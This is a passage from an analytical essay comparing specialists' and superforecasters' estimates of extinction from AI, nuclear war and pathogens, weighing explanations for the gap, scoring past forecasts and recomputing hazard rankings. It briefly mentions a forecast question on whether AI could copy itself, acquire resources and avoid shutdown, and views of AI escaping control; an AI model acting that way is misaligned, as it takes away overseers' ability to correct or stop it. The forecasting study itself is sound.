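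These ratios depend on the spread of estimates, not on the starting estimate. The same recruitment therefore produces a bigger gap in a field where people disagree more, which matters for any ranking of hazards. The tournament's data give some idea of the spread for extinction by 2100. About 160 people, specialists and superforecasters combined, answered each question. The table compares the annual risk implied by a high answer (the 95th percentile) with that implied by a low one (the 5th), excluding answers of exactly zero.

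| Cause of extinction | High answer ÷ low answer | Implied spread, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 489,000 | 1.7 |
| Non-human causes | 66,500 | 1.5 |
| Nuclear weapons | 5,760 | 1.1 |

Opinions about AI varied considerably more than opinions about nuclear war. Superforecasters alone also seem to have disagreed more about AI, and their highest estimate of AI extinction was 100 billion times their lowest. The comparison excludes estimates of exactly zero, which ten people gave for nuclear extinction and seven for AI. Including them would turn the low nuclear answer into zero and make the ratio of high to low infinite. The few nuclear specialists, however, disagreed slightly more about nuclear war than about AI.

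If the most worried tenth really did fill each field, these spreads would give AI specialists about a thousand times the typical person's estimate, and nuclear specialists about a hundred times. In the tournament, both groups gave between seven and eight times the superforecasters' figure. Real recruitment must be much looser than the model, because people also choose jobs for the salary, the supervisor or the city. Suppose instead that a field takes the tenth of people most inclined to join for any reason, and that this inclination has a correlation of r with the logarithm of their estimate. Then:

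log10(own-field gap) = 1.755 × r × spread

A correlation (r) of about 0.3 between worry and career choice is enough to produce the whole AI gap, and a little over 0.4 produces the nuclear one. A fairly weak link could therefore explain all the gaps the tournament found. But the explanation is hard to test this way, because some value of r will fit almost any gap. The calculation is also rough, because superforecasters are not a random sample of the people from whom these fields recruit.

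If selection explains the higher numbers, specialists should have been about as worried when they entered the field as they are now, which researchers could check. If the field drew only the most worried tenth of people, its specialists should also largely agree, because people in that tenth differ from one another less than half as much as people in general. The AI specialists in the tournament varied about as much as the superforecasters, partly because two of them gave far lower numbers than the rest. That counts against such strict selection, but weaker selection, with a correlation of 0.3, would narrow the range too little to notice. Estimates from the 15 people who studied existential risk in general were closer together, mostly within one or two powers of ten.

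*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how strong selection can be even when no career is involved. Its Harvard audience gave a median of about 50% on a questionnaire filled in before the event, so the speakers could not yet have persuaded anyone. Some of the difference from the machine-learning authors' 5% may come from the questionnaire's format, which offered ranges to choose from, and from more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

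Personality, rather than fear, may draw people into a field. In the 2023 project that brought worried experts and sceptics together, the sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute took this as a hint that the sceptics were more conscientious, and some early reviewers guessed that the worried experts were more open to new experiences. If openness draws people both to AI safety and to speculative arguments, the field will have many worried people who didn't join because they were worried. The participants didn't take a personality test, so this is still a guess.

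Selection also leaves open who is mistaken, since the worried tenth could have been right from the start.

### Attention

People who work on a hazard spend their days thinking of ways it could happen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a theory in 1994, known as support theory, in which this alone can raise a probability. They argued that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A rather than B is:

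P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

People tend to give an event a higher total probability when its description is split into parts, because the parts remind them of possibilities they had overlooked. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their answers added up to 73%, although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

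An outsider might think of "a nuclear catastrophe" as one vague possibility, with a support of 1 against 99 for "no catastrophe", and so answer 1%. A specialist with the same evidence thinks separately of an accident, a false alarm, a border war that escalates and a deliberate first strike. If each has a support of 1, the total is 4 against 99, and the specialist's answer is 3.9%, nearly four times as high. The effect can also lower estimates. An engineer who thinks all day about backup pumps and containment walls is splitting up "no catastrophe", which may partly explain why people who run a technology often give low estimates of its dangers.

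If attention explains the gap, the gap should shrink when both groups answer questions that name the same routes to catastrophe. The 2022 forecasts about pathogens roughly fit this prediction, but they are weak evidence because so few biosecurity specialists took part.

If the theory is right, outsiders should also become more worried after spending a long time thinking about how the disaster could unfold. In the 2023 project, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing about AI catastrophe, but their median estimate barely changed, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. This counts against the theory, although the sceptics had already forecast AI risk in the tournament, so most of the effect could have come earlier.

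The reading experiment in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* points the same way. Severin Field chose a passage by Leopold Aschenbrenner because it described a vivid scenario in the near future. If attention is what matters, a vivid passage should be more persuasive, but this one drew much the same response as the news article he used for comparison. Readers found a more sober passage by Stuart Russell the most convincing, and one participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". However, the groups were small, and a five-point agreement scale could easily have missed a reader's estimate moving from 1% to 3%.

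### Incentives

Most of the evidence about incentives concerns who pays for the research. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) added up the grants Open Philanthropy had made by December 2021. They found $196 million for potential risks from AI (not all of it for existential risk), $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for other work on global catastrophes. Much of the remaining money they list came from a few technology billionaires and millionaires. A researcher who concluded that AI was nearly harmless would have had few other funders to ask for money to study the question.

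Cremer and Kemp also argue that the field grew up around an unusual moral outlook and that its standard definitions reflect this. Under the best-known definition, an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach the highest possible level of technology. A world that lived peacefully and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would count. Someone who uses the term this way can give a high probability of existential catastrophe while expecting nobody to die. This can't explain the tournament's extinction figures, because the tournament defined extinction by a population threshold.

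None of this shows that money has changed anyone's estimate. Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy. Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which was co-founded by Jaan Tallinn, one of the technology millionaires on Cremer and Kemp's list. They still published a harsh criticism of the field's dominant ideas. Two people are weak evidence, but their paper would not exist if the funding system punished all dissent.

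In the online argument about the tournament, one commenter wrote that safety workers' job security and status depend entirely on the risk being high. Others replied that AI safety would be an odd choice for anyone who wanted to be rich and famous, and that people with these skills could easily find other work. These replies answer the point about job security better than the point about status, because a researcher who had warned the public for ten years could find another job in a month but would still have to admit to having been wrong.

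Specialists who exaggerate to impress an audience would be expected to give higher numbers in company than in private. The AI specialists in the tournament did the reverse. Their median forecast for human extinction from AI was 6% when they first forecast in private and 3% at the end, after months of exchanging arguments, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. But by then the audience included superforecasters, half the experts had dropped out, and the news may have changed some minds.

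Another approach is to pay people for accuracy. The tournament didn't reward accuracy on its headline forecasts, but Karger described an experiment on short-range questions in which 500 members of the public received no reward for accuracy, 500 received one, and 500 received a reward for predicting what superforecasters would say. Both rewarded groups did better than the unrewarded one, by about the same amount. So when an outcome is decades away, forecasters can be rewarded for predicting other people's answers instead. This wouldn't reveal whether specialists inflate their own estimates, though, because a specialist paid to guess the superforecasters' answer has no reason to disclose their own.

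Conformity may matter more than money. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the tournament participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated others' answers. Someone surrounded by alarmed colleagues might well become more alarmed and come to think that alarm is normal. But someone who is worried for good reasons, and assumes that everyone else has noticed them, would make the same mistake.

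Rosenberg and colleagues found something similar in 2023. For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could reflect pressure to agree, or it could be sensible, because people whose judgment you trust have probably learned something if they change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely.

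Outsiders also have incentives, and several of them push estimates down. AI companies want customers and permissive laws. Scientists in many fields fear the embarrassment of a false alarm, as the climate researchers seem to have done. Superforecasters built their reputations on short-range questions, where a prediction of little change is usually right. Forecasters also can't be embarrassed by giving extinction too low a probability, because no one would survive to see the error.

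### Question wording

People also give very different numbers depending on how a survey asks for them. In the tournament's companion survey of 912 college graduates, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. The organisers later surveyed the same group with a form that began with ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). People then gave their answers as "1 in X".

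The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI fell almost as far. Both changes are larger than any gap between specialists and superforecasters in the tournament, and neither came with new evidence about extinction.

The experiment both changed the format and added the examples, so we can't tell which caused the effect. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader thought odds alone would have a large effect, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections. Another suspected the examples, and suggested testing two more versions, one giving the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and one using odds with only common events. Comparing these versions would separate the effect of the format from that of the examples.

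The lower figure may not be the better one, because some respondents chose the smallest probability on the list. But the percentages may be just as uninformative. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction. When the interviewer asked whether she thought there was no chance of it, she said no, maybe 15%.

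Examples can also make a forecast more accurate, sometimes by raising it. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American's death is caused by a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of around one in 50,000.

By September 2024 the Institute had not tried the odds format on specialists or superforecasters. An employee, speaking personally, expected it to change their estimates less than the public's, because most experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader agreed but pointed out that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. The public's estimate for AI fell by nearly six powers of ten. If specialists' estimates fell by a tenth as many powers of ten, their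 3% would become about 0.8%, and if they fell by a quarter as many, it would become about 0.1%.

A change in wording affects the own-field gap only if it changes the two groups' answers by different factors. If every answer fell a thousandfold, AI specialists would still give about eight times the superforecasters' figure. But if specialists tend to write 1% for anything very unlikely, while superforecasters are willing to write 0.01%, a form that asks for percentages will create a gap on its own. Asking for odds should then close much of it. Someone could test this in an afternoon with past participants in these surveys, and the results would be more informative than repeating the same questions.

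The organisers gave participants a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, most around 5%, which may also have influenced their answers. The specialists' final estimates were fairly close to that figure, and the superforecasters' were well below it. One reader suggested that the superforecasters were more willing to depart from the list, though the specialists could equally have had their own reasons for agreeing with it.

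### Knowledge

If specialists are more worried because they have evidence that others lack, outsiders who hear that evidence should become more worried too. The tournament's debates changed few minds, but the 2023 project was a fairer test of this idea.

It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. The sceptics read essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the organisers asked them to summarise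 each other's views.

After eight weeks, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group moved much further in percentage points, but the two changes are almost the same size as ratios (1.25 and 1.2). Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, rather than to the arguments they had heard. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. This looks like a transfer of knowledge, although it made a concerned participant less worried.

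Rosenberg and colleagues considered four hypotheses about why the groups disagreed:

| Hypothesis | What the project found |
|---|---|
| They hadn't engaged with or understood each other's arguments | Moderate evidence against, since each side could summarise the other's case well |
| They expected different things to happen by 2030 | Explained little of the disagreement |
| They expected different things in the longer run | Substantial support: the median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics |
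| They had different views of the world in general | Some support: the sceptics expected slow change and distrusted long theoretical arguments |

To test the hypothesis about 2030, the organisers and participants proposed about 250 short-term questions whose answers might change people's minds. For the most promising questions, everyone estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would then consider existential catastrophe. The question expected to narrow the gap between the groups most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

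A little arithmetic helps to explain why the figure is so low. A consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of their possible future ones:

estimate now = P(yes) × estimate if yes + P(no) × estimate if no

The sceptics thought there was only about a 1% chance of a "yes", which would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The formula then puts them at 0.09% after a "no", so they expected the most likely answer to barely change their estimate. By the same rule, if two people agree on how likely a "yes" is to any question, their expected disagreement after learning the answer can't be smaller than it is now. People who disagree about AI extinction often make similar forecasts about the next few years, so short-term questions often can't be expected to bring them much closer.

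The 5% is a forecast of how people would react. Someone who expects to dismiss a piece of evidence may find it more disturbing when it arrives, so real events could narrow the gap more than the participants predicted.

The two groups still disagreed widely when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, so the argument was not about whether a few people might survive on remote islands. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, though the sceptics' figure was about eight times their estimate for existential catastrophe. Some sceptics said they considered a 1% risk high.

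The sceptics in the collaboration had heard the case at length and could repeat it accurately, but still didn't believe it. That makes it hard to argue that sceptics are calm only because nobody has explained the danger to them. It doesn't show that they were right. Specialists may have knowledge that takes years to acquire, as a cardiologist does in reading an electrocardiogram, and 80 hours may be too short to pass it on. The arguments may also have failed because they were weak or the listeners were stubborn. Any of these explanations would fit the two medians staying about where they did.

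The groups also disagreed about what should count as evidence. The concerned participants gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, and often started from the fact that the arrival of humans had wiped out many less intelligent species. The sceptics wanted demonstrations, such as an AI system seeking power in a harmful way or the development of new lethal technologies. Field found a similar divide among AI experts, between those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an agent that might escape control. If specialists' extra knowledge is mainly theoretical, a sceptic can learn all of it without changing their estimate.

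How the organisers chose participants also made agreement less likely. They picked sceptics who, after months of debate in the tournament, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and concerned participants whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Anyone whom the arguments had already moved to 4% or 5% was unlikely to be invited.

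## Which group has been right when forecasts could be checked

Months of argument did little to change the views of specialists or sceptics, but some of their forecasts can now be checked against events. This allows a check on the second premise of the case for a discount, that specialists' higher numbers are errors. Specialists have been more accurate than superforecasters on what AI can do, but less accurate on green technology and on how easily novices learn laboratory work.

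### Thirty-eight questions from the tournament

By the summer of 2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. (The organisers count 172 questions in all, presumably because they count each date separately.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the 2022 predictions. Four of the questions asked how well AI would do on tests, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

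| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress. On average, experts gave these results 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

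Treated as a single surprise, the four results give odds of roughly 3 to 1 in favour of the experts. They all depended on how quickly language models improved, and anyone who misjudged that was likely to miss all four. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1, but that would be fair only if the results were independent.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

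In both fields, the experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did. They may have known more about AI and less about hydrogen. Or specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own field's technology, as Tichy found in Austria, and AI happened to be the field where that optimism proved correct. Two fields are too few to tell which explanation is right, but the second possibility makes the AI results weaker evidence of the experts' knowledge than they first appear.

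Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of tournament participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

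Part of the reason is that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who gave such an event a 3% chance gets nearly the same score as one who gave it 1%, although the first thought it three times as likely. Equal accuracy on these questions is therefore weak evidence that the two groups judge rare dangers equally well.

The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their risk estimates for 2100. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions, luck could hide a modest relationship, so the Forecasting Research Institute plans to look again when more questions resolve in 2030. One of those questions is whether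 the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance, and superforecasters gave it 1%.

### Faster than almost everyone expected

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found the same ordering for AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and the developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

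Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

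Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so the result favors his view, though he also lists forecasts he got wrong. Most forecasters were also right on the important point that AI wouldn't yet have much effect on employment or economic output.

Researchers who publish on AI expected some of the slowest progress. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe flowing fluids, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Although these researchers build AI systems, their median forecast on this question was about 28 years too late.

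AI researchers had made better forecasts before. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which reviewed those forecasts after ChatGPT appeared, judged them "just right" overall. Recent progress may have been harder to foresee.

The forecasters Epoch AI surveyed, most of whom shared the safety community's worries, were close to the truth for 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated AI on two other tests, predicting 60% on simple computer tasks, where it scored 72.6%, and 20 percentage points too little on hacking. If fear led people to exaggerate what AI can do, these forecasts should have been too high. But these forecasters were predicting only a year ahead, while the tournament's participants were predicting two or three years ahead.

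### Virologists and beginners

Forecasts about AI and biology were wrong in both directions. Williams and colleagues asked biosecurity specialists and superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and the median answer was after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. On the troubleshooting test, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

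The specialists had also said this ability would make a human-caused epidemic several times more likely, so by their own reasoning their baseline estimate for 2028 was too low almost as soon as they gave it.

A good score on a written test doesn't guarantee success in the laboratory, however. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had equipment but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% finished the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

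Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues had asked forecasters to predict them:

| | Finish with internet only | Finish with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, gave a forecast for the AI group that was nearly eight times too high. The superforecasters' was about three times too high, and the biosecurity experts' fell in between. Both virologists and superforecasters therefore overrated novices' chances in the strict sense, but the difference between them is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters.

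Most of the virologists' error came from overestimating how well beginners would do without AI. They thought nearly a third would succeed, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was to learn. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, whereas superforecasters expected AI to double it. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI improved success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, though anything from a modest decrease to a 2.6-fold increase was plausible. The virologists may therefore have been closer than the superforecasters on how much AI helps.

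Their forecast may also look better in a few years. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Participants in both halves of the trial had rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

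### The attacks that didn't come

For a longer record we have to go back to the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many security specialists expected terrorists to use nuclear or biological weapons. The US senator Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, reported the answers of 85 experts whose opinions he valued. He had asked them about attacks within five and ten years:

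| Question wording | Median, 5 years | Median, 10 years | Mean, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" | 10% | 20% | 29.2% |
| "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" | 10% | 20% | 32.6% |
| "a major chemical weapons terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" | 15% | 15% | 30.5% |
| A dirty-bomb attack "that affects a major portion of a city" | 25% | 40% | 39.8% |

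By 2015 there had been no nuclear, biological or dirty-bomb attack of this kind. The chemical question is harder to judge, because insurgents in Iraq blew up trucks carrying chlorine in 2007 and the survey didn't define "numerous".

If a 10% forecast is exactly right, the event still doesn't happen nine times out of ten. In December 2009 a writer at Arms Control Wonk (2009) made the natural mistake of concluding that, because the world had so far avoided the worst cases, 2010 would have to be a terrible year for the five-year estimates to be valid.

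Suppose a specialist gives a nuclear attack within ten years a 30% chance, about the survey's mean, and a sceptic gives it 1%. Ten quiet years had a 70% chance of happening if the specialist was right and a 99% chance if the sceptic was. The evidence favours the sceptic by the ratio of the two:

0.99 ÷ 0.70 = 1.4

Someone who initially thought the specialist and the sceptic equally likely to be right should now put the probability that the sceptic is right at about 59%. An attack would have favoured the specialist by 30 to 1, whereas it would take roughly nine decades without an attack to favour the sceptic by even 20 to 1.

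Four failed forecasts are stronger evidence than one, but not four times as strong, because the risks are related. Lugar allowed for that and put the combined chance of some such attack within ten years as high as 70%. The experts' view therefore gave a decade without an attack at least a 30% chance. A confident sceptic would have given it nearly 100%, so the result favours the sceptic by no more than about 3 to 1.

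The experts surveyed also forecast how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons, which is a much better test because the answer is a number. Their median forecast was four new nuclear states within ten years and six within twenty. North Korea, which carried out its first test in 2006, was the only clear addition in that time. Only three of the 63 experts who answered the twenty-year question gave a number below two, so nearly all the forecasts were too high.

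Nobody asked outsiders the same question in 2005, so we don't know whether they would have done better. Later nuclear specialists don't seem to share the error. In the 2024 survey, they thought it less likely than superforecasters did that a country other than Iran would acquire nuclear weapons.

### More likely than not

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, made a bolder prediction in his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*. According to IndustryTap, he called a nuclear attack within the decade "more likely than not", meaning a chance of at least 51%. No attack occurred. A caption in Allison (2018), an article also titled *Nuclear Terrorism*, puts the chance of a successful attack in the decade from 2015 at "better than even". No attack occurred in that decade either. At even odds, two decades in a row without an attack would not be very surprising, with a chance of about one in four.

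In December 2008 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, set up by the US Congress, made a similar forecast about weapons of mass destruction in general. It said that "[u]nless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", a terrorist attack with such a weapon was "more likely than not" somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 (quoted in the commission's *The Clock Is Ticking*). The commission (2010) later called this assessment unanimous and added that the weapon was more likely to be biological.

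Critics objected to the prediction at the time. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* criticised the commission for writing more than 100 pages without explaining where its probability came from, except to say that it had talked to many experts. The Arms Control Association reported that one of the commission's own members, Henry Sokolski, also criticised the prediction.

Allison wrote the book, answered Lugar's survey and sat on the commission, so these forecasts are not independent failures. They are also not a fair sample of specialist opinion, because people remember the alarming forecasts. Scouras notes in *Framing the Questions* that analysts' estimates of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism differ widely.

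The commission's "unless" also makes its forecast hard to refute. Governments did act, and by 2005 the programme that Lugar had founded with Senator Sam Nunn had helped destroy 6,624 Soviet nuclear warheads. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster will look like a false alarm afterwards. But anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can offer the same defence, so it should count only where there is evidence that an attack would otherwise have happened. Allison recalled that his critics raised a related objection, that an attack can't be both inevitable and preventable.

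Allison (2009), in *A Response to the Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, answered people who thought the likelihood of an attack "vanishingly small" by pointing out that risk is likelihood multiplied by consequences. This is a good reason to guard plutonium, but it doesn't justify putting the chance of an attack above 50%, because a specialist who raises the probability because the consequences are severe counts those consequences twice.

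A long enough quiet period can rule out the most extreme estimates. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion within the next year at 20%, or perhaps 10%. The writer at Arms Control Wonk (2007) who reported this worked out that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years, and preferred a figure about ten times lower. If the annual risk had stayed the same, the chance of nineteen years without an explosion would be:

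- 1.4% at 20% a year
- 14% at 10% a year
- 68% at 2% a year

Garwin's forecast covered one year, not nineteen, so this doesn't quite make his forecast wrong. But it makes a constant risk of 20% a year very hard to defend, while 2% a year is still entirely believable.

Other warnings came true. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel convened by the World Bank and the World Health Organization, warned of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people. Covid-19 appeared within months and killed millions, though fewer than 50 million. The board deserves credit for naming the right kind of disaster, but it gave no probability or date, and public-health specialists had been issuing similar warnings for years. Pandemics recur, so anyone who keeps predicting one will eventually be right. The terrorism forecasters took a greater risk by giving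 numbers and deadlines, so their misses are easier to count.

### Scoring the end of the world

None of these outcomes is extinction, but the AI results are evidence about how soon AI will become powerful enough to be dangerous, which is one part of an extinction forecast. LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, so anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress now has a reason to raise it. That probably includes some of the sceptics in the 2023 project, who expected slow change. Sceptics who always expected rapid progress, but thought people would stay in control of AI, have much less reason to raise their estimates.

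The ordinary way of scoring forecasts also breaks down. A common method charges a penalty equal to the square of the error. If a forecaster gives an event probability p and its true probability is q, the average penalty is:

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

This sum is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by giving their honest estimate. The first term is the penalty for giving too low a probability to something that then happens. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to apply that penalty, so only the second term could ever count. That term is smallest when p is zero, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would call extinction impossible, whatever they believed.

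Waiting until 2100 won't do much to show which group was right either. The tournament's AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by then at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. If humanity is still here in 2100, that will favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1 (0.9962 ÷ 0.97).

Forecasts of smaller disasters can be scored, but the scores could mislead readers about which group is right on extinction. In 2026 superforecasters thought a comparatively small AI disaster by 2050 was more likely than experts did, even though the superforecasters of 2022 had thought extinction far less likely than experts did. If such a disaster happens by 2050, superforecasters will get the better score despite their lower estimate of extinction.

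## Whether the correction removes AI from first place

Accuracy on short-range forecasts doesn't show whose extinction forecasts are right, so nobody knows how much the specialists overrate their hazards, if they do at all. But we can still work out how much more specialists would have to overrate AI than the other hazards for AI to lose first place.

### What a discount does to a ranking

Any specialist estimate e can be written as

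e = k × r

where k is the inflation factor and r is the warranted probability. If k is the same in every field, AI's share of the total is

e(AI) ÷ sum of all e = k × r(AI) ÷ (k × sum of all r) = r(AI) ÷ sum of all r

Dividing every estimate by the same factor lowers the total but leaves each hazard's rank and share unchanged. Suppose specialists give three hazards 8%, 4% and 2%, and all of them exaggerate fourfold. The corrected figures are 2%, 1% and 0.5%. The total falls from 14% to 3.5%, but the first hazard still makes up 57% of it.

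If the fields exaggerate by different factors, AI stays above another hazard j as long as

k(AI) ÷ k(j) < e(AI) ÷ e(j)

The right-hand side is AI's lead before any correction. If AI specialists overstated their risk a thousandfold and the other specialists overstated theirs five hundredfold, AI would still rank first as long as its lead was more than twofold.

### The 2022 medians, corrected

We need a value for r to calculate this, and nobody has one. The superforecasters' medians from the 2022 tournament can stand in for it, because the same people forecast every hazard. The choice is provisional, since the Forecasting Research Institute found the superforecasters about as accurate as the specialists on the questions that have resolved.

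| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Inflation factor | Corrected | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, AI | 3% | 7.9 | 0.38% | 66% | 82% |
| Extinction, nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 7.4 | 0.074% | 12% | 16% |
| Extinction, engineered pathogens | 1% | 100 | 0.01% | 22% | 2% |
| Catastrophe, AI | 12% | 5.6 | 2.13% | 52% | 31% |
| Catastrophe, nuclear weapons | 8% | 2.0 | 4% | 35% | 58% |
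| Catastrophe, engineered pathogens | 3% | 3.8 | 0.8% | 13% | 12% |

Nuclear war would overtake AI as the top extinction risk only if AI's inflation factor were more than about 5.5 times the nuclear one. The measured ratio is about 1.1, so AI stays first. For catastrophe, AI leads nuclear war by a factor of only 1.5, and the measured ratio is 2.8, so nuclear war takes first place.

The correction is somewhat circular, because dividing each specialist estimate by its gap with the superforecasters gives back the superforecasters' estimate, so the corrected ranking is theirs. Accepting that ranking means attributing the whole gap to specialist error. A milder correction treats only a fraction f of each gap as error, measured on a logarithmic scale, so that k = gap^f. Nuclear catastrophe then overtakes AI catastrophe when 2.8^f is greater than 1.5, which happens when f is above about 0.4. For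 extinction, AI stays first for any f from 0 to 1.

The result also depends on the date. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with its organisers, gives medians for 2030 and 2050 as well. Combining them with the nuclear medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation) gives:

| Outcome | AI's lead over nuclear war | Ratio of inflation factors | First after correction |
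|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 1.0 | 10 | Nuclear war |
| Extinction by 2050 | 9.2 | 3.1 | AI |
| Extinction by 2100 | 5.5 | 1.1 | AI |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35 | 17.5 | Nuclear war |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 1.5 | 3.7 | Nuclear war |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 1.5 | 2.8 | Nuclear war |

For 2030, AI specialists and nuclear specialists each gave their own hazard a 0.02% chance of causing extinction, and nuclear specialists gave the higher chance of catastrophe. Before correction, AI therefore ranks first only for the middle and end of the century. Superforecasters and AI specialists differed by a factor of 200 on extinction by 2030, but by much less on 2100.

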